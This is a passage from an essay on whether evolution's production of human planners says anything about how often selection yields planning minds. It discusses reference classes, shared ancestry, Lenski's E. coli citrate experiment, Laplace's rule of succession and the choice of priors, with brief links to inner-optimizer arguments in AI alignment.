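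Lineweaver also objects to the class itself. Sagan was looking for the "functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creature able to build and operate radio telescopes, and only one species on Earth qualifies. Lineweaver considers it unreasonable to define a group so narrowly that it excludes chimpanzees and then expect creatures from other planets to belong to it. He repeated the point years later in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, calling it meaningless to say that humans had an average chance, among all species, of becoming humans at our level of technology.

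Hanson (2022), in *Our Level In the Great Filter*, replied that a class can make sense even if Earth has only one member of it. His class consists of civilizations at roughly our stage, such as those that have mastered nuclear power and spaceflight, which have a similar chance of going on to reshape the visible universe. He accepts that this excludes chimpanzees. It is sensible to require that members of a reference class have similar prospects, but a frequency also requires members whose outcomes are known, and Hanson's class has none. Lineweaver's objection therefore seems right to me when applied to any rate for open-ended planners. It has less force against a rate for internal planners in general, because the definition of an internal planner isn't tailored to humans, and a crow or an octopus could meet it.

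Mussini's reply to Lineweaver is mainly about dates. Lineweaver had noted that octopuses and humans have been evolving separately for about 600 million years and that octopuses still show no sign of building telescopes. Mussini accepts the date of the split but argues that octopus intelligence evolved much later. Early cephalopods probably had simple brains like that of the living *Nautilus*, and most of the period that Lineweaver counts as failure had passed before octopuses appeared. In most of the other lineages, too, the traits that human culture builds on (general intelligence, social life, tool use and socially transmitted behaviour) arose within roughly the last hundred million years.

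This is a good reply for those traits, which are nearer to the loose threshold than to the strict one. Mussini also argues that the last step to human-like intelligence can't be much of an obstacle, since hominins took less than ten million years over it. This is much less convincing, because he can measure the speed of only the lineage that reached it, and that speed doesn't show how many others would ever have started.

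The dispute divides biologists from physical scientists less neatly than Mayr and Lineweaver suggest. *SETI in vivo* (2017) points out that even Stephen Jay Gould, the biologist best known for stressing the role of accident in evolution, regarded intelligence as a niche that evolution could reach.

A single success also doesn't have to mean that success is improbable. Mills and colleagues describe two other explanations for a trait that seems to have evolved only once: the first lineage to evolve it may have prevented later ones from doing so, or other lineages may have evolved it and left no trace. They give the example of algae and plants, whose ancestors gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as unique until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million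 years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, more than half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them. An extinct species of planner might be just as hard to recognise, because fossils don't preserve plans.

### Selection for general competence without circularity

The frequency claim is about lineages that underwent selection for general competence, and none of the three classes quite matches that set. Lineages that were never selected for general competence provide no evidence of how often such selection produces a planner. The strength of the selection also matters. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) notes that stronger selection within a niche leads to more convergence.

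Nobody can observe what selection rewarded in apes five million years ago, and inferring it from the outcome is circular. Suppose we conclude that selection favoured general competence in the ancestors of humans because humans are generally competent, and that it didn't in the ancestors of clams because clams aren't. We would then count every success as a trial and exclude every failure, so the success rate would be 100 percent however evolution works.

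Lineweaver makes a version of this inference when he takes the unchanging relative brain size of most species as "evidence for an absence of selection pressure towards higher E.Q." He may be right, but relative brain size would also have stayed the same if selection had favoured larger brains all along and their energy demands, or a lack of suitable mutations, had stopped them from evolving. Mayr allowed for both explanations when he wrote that high intelligence is rare either because natural selection doesn't favour it or because it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

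Mayr didn't have to decide whether selection rarely favoured general competence or often favoured it without producing intelligence, since intelligence is rare either way. But the difference matters for estimating how often such selection produces an internal planner. If one lineage in 1,000 became an internal planner, we would observe the same animals whether selection had favoured general competence only in that lineage or in all of them. The success rate would be one out of one in the first case and one out of 1,000 in the second.

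To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to choose the trials by a feature they can measure without looking at brains or behaviour. Environmental variability is a natural candidate. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, the number of different situations an organism faces determines whether built-in search is a net benefit. There is some support from animals too. Mussini reports that only one proposed driver of intelligence in mammals and birds, life in variable, complex niches, also applies to octopuses and their relatives.

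The criterion does include failures, meaning cases where selection didn't produce a planner. PBS's *Exhibit asks what does it mean to be human* describes a Smithsonian exhibition on how climate change may have shaped the way our ancestors adapted. But the same climate swings would also have affected everything else living in the region, including antelopes, baboons and *Paranthropus*, and none of these became an open-ended planner. Plants cope with variable conditions through dormant seeds, and some bacteria form spores. Under this criterion they would count as real trials in which a ready-made response evolved and no planner was needed.

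Whether choosing cases by the variety of their surroundings avoids circularity depends on how that variety is measured. A more capable animal can live in more places, so its abilities partly determine how varied its surroundings are. *Homo* repeatedly spread into new regions, and van Holstein and Foley suggest that new ways of making a living made this possible. The range of habitats that *Homo* occupied is therefore partly a result of its competence and can't serve as independent evidence of the selection pressures it faced. The "variable niches" of octopuses have the same problem. Records of past temperature, rainfall or sea level are safer, provided they cover the places where a lineage lived before its brain grew.

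The timescale of change also matters. When conditions change over tens of thousands of years, a population can adapt genetically without any individual having to work anything out. Search during life is useful when conditions change within a lifetime. An elephant lives through the yearly cycle of seasons many times, while an insect that lives for a few weeks never sees a full cycle. So the measure has to be how much conditions vary within a lifetime, which puts an elephant and a fly from the same valley in different classes.

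Even then, a variable climate is only a rough stand-in for a variety of tasks. Animals in a desert with scorching days and freezing nights may face a single problem, which a burrow solves. Variability can also end a trial early. Van Holstein and Foley's results are consistent with climate playing a larger role in the extinction of hominin species than in their origin. Climate variability is still the best of these criteria, because we could in principle use it to find trials that failed. But neither Mussini nor Lineweaver counts lineages this way, so we have no count of trials or successes for the class that the frequency claim needs.

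### Species, individuals and genes

After choosing a class, we still have to choose what to count within it. The usual unit is the species, but the number of species depends partly on how specialists draw the lines between them. Hawks, in *When anthropologists argue about species, is it evidence, or ego?*, mentions a recent debate over whether to double the number of recognised species of bovids, the family that includes cattle and antelopes. If specialists did so, a species-level count would include more failures, though what evolution had done would be unchanged.

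Fossil species are even harder to count. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, researchers have found the remains of about 6,000 hominins but don't agree on how many species these represent. In a thesis on early African hominins, Maxwell found that the apparent rises and falls in their diversity mostly reflect which rocks researchers have been able to sample.

Jacob Cannell's argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* depends on judging humans as a species. He compares them with what one would expect from "a typical draw of a great apes species". Many individual humans fail to reproduce, but he calls this "completely irrelevant at the species level". For him, a failure would be a species that became intelligent and then died out because it stopped reproducing, and he sees no ruins of one. Writers who point to voluntarily childless people are counting individuals,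 so they can find many failures in the same history.

Some of Cannell's commenters prefer to count genes. One imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while each copy slightly lowers reproduction across the whole species. The gene spreads until everyone carries it, even if the species then dies out. By Cannell's method, that extinction would be a total failure, even though selection among genes worked as usual.

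These disagreements are about mismatch, where the choice of unit can reverse the verdict. For the frequency claim it mainly changes the size of the sample. Billions of people can plan, but they don't amount to billions of successes, because they all inherited nearly the same genes from the same evolutionary history. In the same way, running a million copies of a trained network doesn't turn one training run into a million. (Individuals are the right unit for a different comparison, between training a network and what a single human brain learns in its lifetime.)

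The best unit for the frequency claim is a population evolving under selection over its whole history, because that is what natural selection acts on when it produces a planner or fails to. With this unit, our ancestors no longer count as failures, and the eight billion people alive today are part of a single success.

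## Counting cases that share ancestors

Counting lineages instead of species removes some double counting but not all, because any two lineages share a history up to the point where they split. If a hundred species of monkey could plan, and all had inherited the ability from one ancestor, planning would have evolved only once among them. The other ninety-nine species would be evidence that planning tends to last once a lineage has it, but they would give little evidence of how often it arises.

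### Shared history in a small tree

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagines a biologist who measures brain size and body size in eight species and looks for a relationship. The usual statistical methods treat the eight species as independent, which would be reasonable if all eight lineages had split from one ancestor at the same moment and evolved separately since. But if four lineages diverged long ago and each split in two recently, the eight species form four pairs of close relatives. The two species in each pair share most of their evolutionary history, so the measurements of one largely repeat those of the other. Felsenstein concludes that the biologist then has very nearly four independent data points.

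The size of the effect is easy to work out. If traits drift at random, as in Felsenstein's model, the correlation ρ between two species equals the fraction of their history that they share. Suppose n species all share the same fraction with one another. Their average is then only as informative as the average of this many independent observations:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

A pair that shares 90 percent of its history counts as 1.05 observations, so the four pairs count as about 4.2. A hundred species that share 90 percent of their history count as 1.1, and adding more species hardly helps because the total can never exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

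Picking species at random doesn't help either. Felsenstein describes two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who draws 50 of the 200 is in effect still sampling from two species without knowing it.

Felsenstein's remedy is to analyse differences between relatives. A and B differ only because of changes since they split, and the same is true of C and D, so the two differences are independent. Repeating this down the tree turns eight species into seven independent comparisons. For a trait that an animal either has or lacks, such as planning, the equivalent is to look for where in the tree it appeared or disappeared.

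Felsenstein allows one exception, for traits that respond almost immediately to current conditions. Ancestry doesn't matter for these traits, so each species counts as an independent case. He doubts that this happens often, and it seems especially unlikely for an ability that needs a lot of brain tissue.

### Traits that arose only once

Correcting for relatedness doesn't help much when the changes of interest all happened on a single branch. All mammals, and only mammals, produce milk and have a particular set of middle ear bones. There are thousands of mammal species, but both traits arose once, on the same branch. Darwin warned against inferring a connection from this sort of pattern, but Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that standard tests still indicate one.

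Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why. Let T be the total length of all the branches in the tree, and t the length of the branch where both traits appeared. If each trait arises exactly once, at a random place, the chance that a given one lands on that branch is t/T. The chance that two unrelated traits both land there is (t/T)². If the traits are completely linked, the second follows the first, and the chance is just t/T. The data therefore favour a link by a factor of

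$$\frac{t/T}{(t/T)^2}=\frac{T}{t}.$$

If the branch makes up one fiftieth of the tree's total length, the factor is 50. If the biologist then doubles that length by adding species with neither trait, the factor becomes 100, even though neither trait has changed again.

Uyeda and colleagues don't think the test is completely unreasonable. Neither trait appeared or disappeared anywhere else in the tree, which would be a real coincidence if the traits were unlinked. But the calculation assumes that researchers chose the traits without knowing where they occur. Usually they do know, and the coincidence often drew their attention to the traits in the first place.

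The same problem affects the claim that selection for general competence produces open-ended planners. Open-ended planning, language, very large brains and an unusually wide range of habitats all appear on the human branch. A test for a link between any two of these traits could come out strongly positive, and adding species that have neither trait, such as beetles, could make the result stronger.

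One remedy Uyeda and colleagues propose is to treat a one-off event as a rival explanation. They apply it to 22 species of lizard, in which earlier researchers had found that muscle composition depends on how a species escapes predators. The sample included horned lizards, which squirt blood from their eye sockets and are unusual in many other ways. When Uyeda and colleagues allowed for one-off shifts in the model, they found a well-supported shift on the horned lizards' branch, but escape behaviour still explained some of the remaining variation. The method could separate the two explanations because other lizards had also changed their escape behaviour. Open-ended planning evolved only on the human branch, so setting that branch aside leaves no variation to explain.

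### How many times planning arose

Planning for a future need is a better candidate, since several groups of animals may be capable of it. Whether other great apes, monkeys, rats, elephants, dolphins, corvids and cuttlefish can plan is disputed. Even if we generously assume that all seven groups can, the number of times planning evolved independently depends on what their ancestors could do.

| Assumption about ancestors | Origins among mammals and birds | Origins including cuttlefish |
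|---|---|---|
| The common ancestor of mammals and birds could plan | 1 | 2 |
| Planning arose once in mammals and once in birds | 2 | 3 |
| Primates, rodents, elephants, dolphins and corvids each evolved it separately | 5 | 6 |

The number of trials changes too. Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor roughly 320 million years ago. If that ancestor could plan, a lizard that can't plan has lost the ability, so it doesn't count as a trial in which selection failed to produce a planner. Six of Mussini's eight large-brained lineages are mammals or birds, and they would count as one trial. Cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) would add one or two more, so the loose count of seven successes in eight would become two in two or three in three. The success rate would be at least as high as before, but it would rest on much less evidence.

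The obvious way to choose between the first two rows is to prefer the history with fewer changes. Lizards, turtles and crocodiles are all more closely related to birds than to mammals, and none has shown good evidence of planning, though researchers have hardly tested them. By this count, two separate origins are the better explanation, because they require only two changes, while a single early origin requires one gain and at least three losses, or more if most birds can't plan.

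Counting changes is reasonable only if gains and losses are about equally likely. Let g be the chance that a lineage gains planning and l the chance that it loses it. Two gains have a probability of roughly g², and one gain followed by three losses has a probability of roughly gl³, so separate origins are the better explanation only if g is greater than l³. If l is 10 percent, g has to be above one in 1,000. But g is close to what we wanted to estimate. Someone who already thinks planning arises easily will count two origins and take that as confirmation, even though someone who thinks it almost never arises would count one from the same animals.

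Evidence from brains could avoid this circularity. Three relevant studies, published in *Science* in 2025, examine the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals and the regions that birds use for complex tasks. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how the circuits that process sensory information develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits do similar jobs, but the embryos make the neurons at different times and in different regions. The researchers take this as a sign that birds and mammals evolved their advanced sensory processing separately.

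In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen other cells' activity, were shared. Excitatory neurons had diverged across much of the pallium, but not in the hippocampal region. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. They also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar across species. Excitatory neurons were less consistently similar, but some in the bird pallium closely resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

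These results make separate origins more plausible if planning depends on the parts of the pallium that diverged. If it depends mainly on the hippocampus, where the rat recordings came from, the common ancestor may already have had much of what planning needs. That ancestor still might not have planned, just as the common ancestor of birds and bats had the forelimbs that later became wings but couldn't fly. The studies also used chickens, which aren't among the birds with strong evidence of planning, and none of them tested planning. The results make two origins in mammals and birds somewhat more likely than one, but the number remains uncertain.

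Cephalopods would be a much more clearly separate case. Mills and colleagues note that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny, unintelligent marine worm, so an octopus or cuttlefish that plans would count as a second origin on almost any view. It would also be more independent because mammals and birds both started from a vertebrate brain, so planning in both might only show that it evolves easily from that starting point. However, the evidence that any cephalopod plans is some of the weakest in the list.

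### Origins missing from the record

The count could also be too low. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that many apparently unique innovations may have arisen several times, with the other instances since lost. Mills and colleagues describe the two comparisons behind his argument. First, apparently unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from more than 540 million years ago, as expected if time destroys the evidence of repeats. Second, Vermeij looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between half and three quarters of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out and leave nothing behind. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that Vermeij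 concluded that separate lineages have probably converged on the same adaptations throughout the history of life.

The link between age and uniqueness might have another cause. UC Davis's *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined and Grown More Predictable Over Time* describes a later study in which Vermeij and Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 unique traits in molluscs. Of these, 46 arose in the group's first 96 million years, about one every two million years. The other 50 arose over 444 million years, about one every nine million. Vermeij explains the decline here by saying that early events in any history tend to be new, while later ones increasingly repeat what came before. If he is right, some of the old innovations that look unique really are unique.

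Vermeij's argument helps less with open-ended planning than with, say, the origin of complex cells. Open-ended planning is recent, and most of the large brains it might have evolved from appeared within the last hundred million years, so any earlier instances have had less time to vanish. They could still have vanished, but for every lost lineage of planners there may be many lost lineages that faced equally varied conditions and never planned, and we can't count those either. So missing records make the rate more uncertain but don't clearly raise it.

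A first success can also prevent later ones. Bacteria evolved two ways of getting energy from light, one based on chlorophyll and one on retinal, a relative of vitamin A. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that these two kept a third from evolving, even if a third might have evolved easily in their absence. The paper objects to inferring that an innovation is hard to evolve because it is rare, since that treats innovations as "independent rolls of the dice". On this view, lineages that share a planet aren't fully independent, even if they share almost no ancestry.

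### What twelve flasks show that one cannot

Separate flasks remove both problems, since nothing that evolves in one can spread to another or compete with what lives there. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and fed them a little glucose each day. The liquid they grew in also contained about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but the ancestor couldn't use citrate as food when oxygen was present. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate after about 31,000 generations. None of the other eleven had done so by 70,000.

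In one of the twelve flasks, the bacteria evolved the ability to eat a food supply they had previously left unused. Someone who had watched only that flask might naturally have concluded that selection finds such abilities given enough time, while someone who had watched any one of the others for decades might have concluded that *E. coli* can't do it. Even all twelve flasks leave a wide range of plausible success rates, from about 0.2 to 38 percent.

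Some results from a single flask do generalise. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70 percent fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, and two populations typically differed by only a few percent. Anyone who had generalised from one flask would have been right about fitness and badly wrong about citrate, and they couldn't have known from that flask alone which conclusion to trust. We are in the same position with human evolution, because large brains, planning and language might each be something that happens nearly every time or something that happens once in twelve.

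The team also freezes samples throughout the experiment (the Barrick lab's *80,000 Generations* reports the freezing of a recent batch), so it can restart evolution from an earlier point. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that citrate use rarely re-evolved in these replays, and never from bacteria sampled before generation 20,000.

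To find out why, they inserted the first mutation needed for citrate use into bacteria from different stages of the successful population's history. In the original ancestor, the mutation seemed to raise fitness by only about 1 percent. Mutations that improved growth on glucose helped more, so early citrate users would have lost out to competitors. In 11 of 23 later strains the mutation was harmful, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent. Citrate use became likely only after further mutations had made the first mutation beneficial again and competition had slowed. This is an example of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised for inner optimizers. The finished ability was very valuable throughout, but for much of the time selection didn't favour the first step towards it.

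In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that the outcome depended on a rare history. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. They also got citrate users within a week or two when they kept the glucose but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily. A broken gene makes it harder for Lenski's strain to use citrate fully, and they think that with their strain all twelve flasks would probably have produced citrate users quickly.

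They may be right about that, but one in twelve could still be right for Lenski's strain and schedule. *E. coli* has no single rate of evolving to use citrate. The strength of selection and a single broken gene can move the rate from under a tenth to nearly one. A rate for internal planners would presumably be at least as sensitive to where a lineage starts and what selection rewards.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, could directly vary what selection rewarded because their organisms were computer programs. In a system called Avida, programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time, and they get extra time for performing logic functions. The hardest function, which compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Someone who saw only one of those 23 would have the same record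 as someone who saw only the citrate flask, one success in one trial, even though the underlying rate was more than five times as high in Avida.

The successful populations reached the hardest function by building on simpler ones. They took different routes, and no particular intermediate step was essential. But the simpler functions had to be rewarded too. When Lenski and colleagues ran another 50 populations in which only the hardest function earned extra time, none evolved it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little planning was a net benefit to a mouse. In effect, they are betting that animal evolution was more like the first 50 populations than the second.

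## Estimating a rate from one success

If we treat the human lineage as a single trial, we have seen only that trial, and it succeeded. Someone who had seen only the citrate flask would have the same record. The oldest formula for estimating a rate from such a record is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace first stated in 1774.

### Laplace's rule

Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every rate θ between 0 and 1 is equally probable. In terms of the earlier example, the bag holds equal numbers of every possible kind of coin. After s successes in n trials, the probability of each θ is proportional to its likelihood, θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of θ over this posterior:

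$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{\,s+1}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{\,s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\theta}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no trials, this gives 1/2. After one success, the posterior density is 2θ, so a rate of 0.8 is twice as probable as a rate of 0.4, and the average becomes

$$\int_0^1 \theta\cdot 2\theta\,d\theta=\frac{2}{3}.$$

One success therefore moves the estimate from 50 to 67 percent.

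Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the reasoning back to Thomas Bayes, an English minister who had some basic results by the late 1740s. David Hume had challenged philosophers in 1748 to explain why past experience gives us any reason to expect the same in future, and Zabell suspects that Bayes was answering him. In an illustration that became notorious, Laplace took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Critics who mocked this often left out his next point, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the record. Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's main English advocate, called its probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise. Other knowledge could also lower the probability that selection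 produces planners, since brains use a lot of energy and half-built planners may perform badly.

Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, was more cautious about first cases. He imagined a person who sees the sun for the first time and wonders whether it will return, but he left the first appearance out of the calculation. Zabell explains that for Price the first trial establishes only that the event is possible. By this method, human evolution would be only an existence proof, and the estimate would stay at 50 percent until a second case turned up. Price's caution makes sense when the event itself prompted the question, as human evolution did here.

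Laplace's rule requires the trials to be exchangeable, meaning that a given set of results is equally probable in any order. Zabell points out that sunrises don't meet this condition. The sun is much more likely to rise tomorrow and fail to rise the day after than the reverse. Hominins don't meet it for a similar reason. If an ancestral species couldn't plan and its descendant could, the lineage gained planning, and in the reverse order the lineage lost it. There is no reason to think that gains and losses are equally probable, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to a list of 17 related species.

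The other assumption, that every rate is equally probable, usually rests on the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour one. Zabell calls this the rule's Achilles' heel. John Maynard Keynes asked whether the principle implies that, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

A more practical problem is that the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Laplace's method gives a probability of (m + 1)/(M + t) to an outcome that has occurred m times in M trials, where t is the number of possible outcomes. If a lineage either produces an open-ended planner or doesn't, t is 2 and the human case gives 2/3. But we could list four outcomes: no learning, learning only, planning for a future need, and open-ended planning. The same case then gives 2/5.

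### How far one success can move an estimate

The family of Beta distributions lets us vary the starting point. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each θ a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so one success changes the mean from

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}.$$

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Using a Beta(a, b) prior is like having already seen a + b trials, so a single result matters less when a + b is larger.

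A more general result holds for any prior. Let m be the prior mean and σ² the prior variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. One success multiplies the probability of each θ by θ/m, where dividing by m keeps the total at one. The new mean is therefore

$$\frac{E[\theta^2]}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2+m^2}{m}=m+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

One success raises the estimated rate by the prior variance divided by the prior mean. The uniform prior has a variance of 1/12 and a mean of 1/2, so its estimate rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3.

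Two people can start with the same estimate of a success rate and reach very different estimates after one success. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect a rate of 1 percent. Anna's prior is Beta(1, 99), which puts more than 99 percent of the probability on rates below 5 percent. One success moves her estimate to about 2 percent. Ben's prior is Beta(0.01, 0.99), and the same success moves his estimate to about 50 percent. His prior puts 87 percent of the probability on rates below one in a million, but also about 0.7 percent on rates above one half. A success on the first trial would be extremely unlikely if the rate were below one in a million, so that part of his prior almost disappears. His posterior, Beta(1.01, 0.99), is close to the uniform distribution that Laplace assumed before any trials.

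The formula also shows that one success settles little by itself, because its effect on the estimate depends on the prior. If someone is certain of the rate, the variance is zero and the estimate doesn't move. The variance is m(1 − m) for someone certain that selection either always or never produces a planner, and one success then moves their estimate to 100 percent, however low it was before. Under every other prior, the size of the move is between these extremes.

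Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the rate θ could use a prior that is uniform in log θ, with equal probability for each factor of ten between one in a million and 1. Its density is proportional to 1/θ, and its mean is about 7 percent. One success multiplies the density by θ, which cancels the 1/θ and leaves a uniform distribution with a mean of 50 percent. Extending the range down to one in a trillion lowers the starting estimate to 3.6 percent, but one success still raises it to 50 percent. From then on, a person with this prior gives the same estimates that Laplace would give with one fewer success, and so agrees with Price about how to treat the first case.

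None of these priors allows for a law without exceptions, such as "strong enough selection for general competence always produces planners." A uniform prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero, and no number of successes can raise it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes how Haldane, a British scientist, avoided this in 1932. He put half of the prior on such a law and spread the other half evenly over all rates. The estimate of θ then starts at 3/4, and one success moves it to 8/9. In a variant that splits the first half equally between "always" and "never", the estimate moves from 1/2 to 5/6.

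Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects to a very similar prior by the statistician Harold Jeffreys because the probability it gives the law is arbitrary and no data can determine what it should be. That is true, but setting the probability to zero is also a choice. As Zabell notes, anyone who does so claims to be certain, before any evidence, that the law is false.

### The rate for each reference class

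The table applies Laplace's rule to the strict counts (open-ended planners only) and the loose counts (any evidence of planning for a future need) from the earlier comparison of reference classes. It leaves out Neanderthals; including them would raise the first figure to 16 percent.

| Class and threshold | Successes and trials | Estimate with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hominins, strict | 1 of 17 | 11% |
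| Hominins, loose | Up to 17 of 17 | Up to 95% |
| Large-brained lineages, strict | 1 of 8 | 20% |
| Large-brained lineages, loose | 7 of 8 | 80% |
| All species, strict, with Lineweaver's total | 1 of 100 million | 1 in 50 million |
| All species, strict, with Mayr's total | 1 of 50 billion | 1 in 25 billion |
| Earth-like planets, strict | 1 of 1 | 67% |

The rates span about ten orders of magnitude, even if we use only the strict counts. They are rates of different things, as Mayr's and Sagan's were, but someone who asks "how often does selection produce a planner?" and picks a row without justifying the choice can get almost any answer.

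Changing the prior makes much less difference in the larger classes. With the log-uniform prior (extended down far enough to include very low rates), s successes in n trials give an estimate of s/(n + 1). The strict hominin estimate falls by about half, from 11 to 6 percent, as does the lowest figure in the table, from one in 25 billion to one in 50 billion. With a single trial, the estimate depends mainly on the prior. One success gives 67 percent with a uniform prior, 50 percent with a log-uniform one and 2 percent with Anna's.

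Whether a uniform prior is defensible also depends on the class. Zabell shows that this prior makes every possible number of successes equally probable in advance. For Mayr's 50 billion species, it implies that we should expect about 25 billion species of open-ended planners and that a planet like Earth would almost certainly have at least one, which nobody believes. It also contradicts a uniform prior over planets, which gives an even chance that such a planet would have none, so the two priors can't both be right.

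With 50 billion trials, this mistake barely affects the estimated rate per species, but it matters when we ask about planets. Suppose another planet also had 50 billion species. After one success on Earth, the uniform prior gives a 75 percent chance that the other planet would have at least one open-ended planner, while the log-uniform prior gives 50 percent.

For hominins, a uniform prior makes every number of open-ended planners from zero to 17 species equally probable, with an average of eight or nine. This isn't absurd for close relatives of a species that succeeded. The assumption that the species are exchangeable is harder to defend. And if the hominins all inherited planning, the loose figure of 95 percent measures how reliably they kept it rather than how often selection produces it.

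The uniform prior is harder to defend for the loose count of large-brained lineages. Researchers chose these animals for being clever, so anyone who knew that would have expected a high count before looking. If shared ancestry reduces the seven successes in eight to two in two or three in three, Laplace's rule still gives an estimated rate of 75 or 80 percent.

Indifference seems most natural for Earth-like planets, where we have the least idea what to expect, but this is also where it most affects the estimate. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so two of the three trials behind the 67 percent are imaginary. The frequency claim is about lineages selected for general competence, and an estimate for them has a similar problem, because the human success is the only undisputed case so far.

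### Life's early start on Earth

Astrobiologists have analyzed a similar problem in detail. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many people take this as evidence that life arises easily. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) examined how strongly this one case supports that conclusion.

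In their model, life has a constant chance λ per billion years of arising on a planet with suitable conditions. They also allow for the fact that someone has to be there to ask. On Earth, it took nearly four billion years for life to produce creatures who wonder about its origin. If evolution always needs about that long, nobody could yet be living on a planet of Earth's age where life started late, so an early start is partly what any observer would find. Spiegel and Turner therefore consider only planets where life started in time for observers to evolve. The probability that it started as early as it did on Earth is then

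$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_2}},$$

where Δt₁ is the time within which life actually arose and Δt₂ is the time within which it had to arise. When λ is very large, this is close to 1. When λ is very small, it is close to Δt₁/Δt₂. The early start can therefore favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁. With optimistic figures of 0.2 and 3 billion years, the factor is 15. With conservative figures of 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, it is only about 1.1.

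Spiegel and Turner combined the optimistic figures with three priors for λ, each with an upper limit of 1,000 per billion years. A prior uniform in λ makes it 99.9 percent probable, before any evidence, that λ is above 1. A prior uniform in the average waiting time, 1/λ, makes it about 99.9 percent probable that λ is below 1 (with a lower limit of 0.001). Although both priors sound neutral, they start with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in opposite directions, so evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 15 barely changes either conclusion. The evidence made a visible difference only with a prior uniform in log λ, which had the probability that λ is below 1 falling from 50 percent to about 12 percent. Spiegel and Turner think this prior represents our ignorance best, but its result also depends on its limits. Lowering the bottom limit, for instance to a rate at which life arises about once in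 the observable universe, makes very low rates more probable again.

An earlier analysis by Tamara Davis and Charles Lineweaver, the sceptic about intelligence, had concluded that life is probably common on Earth-like planets. Spiegel and Turner traced this conclusion to an unstated prior, uniform in the probability that life arises within a billion years. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had already used a log-uniform prior and found that the data couldn't rule out that Earth hosted the only origin of life in the universe. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018) accepted that an absolute estimate is more or less impossible unless we know the correct prior.

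Spiegel and Turner treat the evidence more strictly than Laplace did. They give no weight to the fact that life exists on Earth, because a lifeless Earth would have had no observers, and use only the timing of its appearance. If we treated human planning the same way, its existence wouldn't raise the estimate at all, and its timing would suggest a low rate, since open-ended planners took billions of years to appear. Spiegel and Turner similarly consider the late arrival of radio technology weak evidence that it is rare.

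### Whether any prior is uninformative

It would help if one prior could be shown to assume nothing. There are at least four candidates, and after one success in one trial they give four different estimates:

- Uniform in log θ: 50 percent.
- Uniform in θ: 67 percent.
- The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½): 75 percent.
- The Haldane prior, which is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)): 100 percent.

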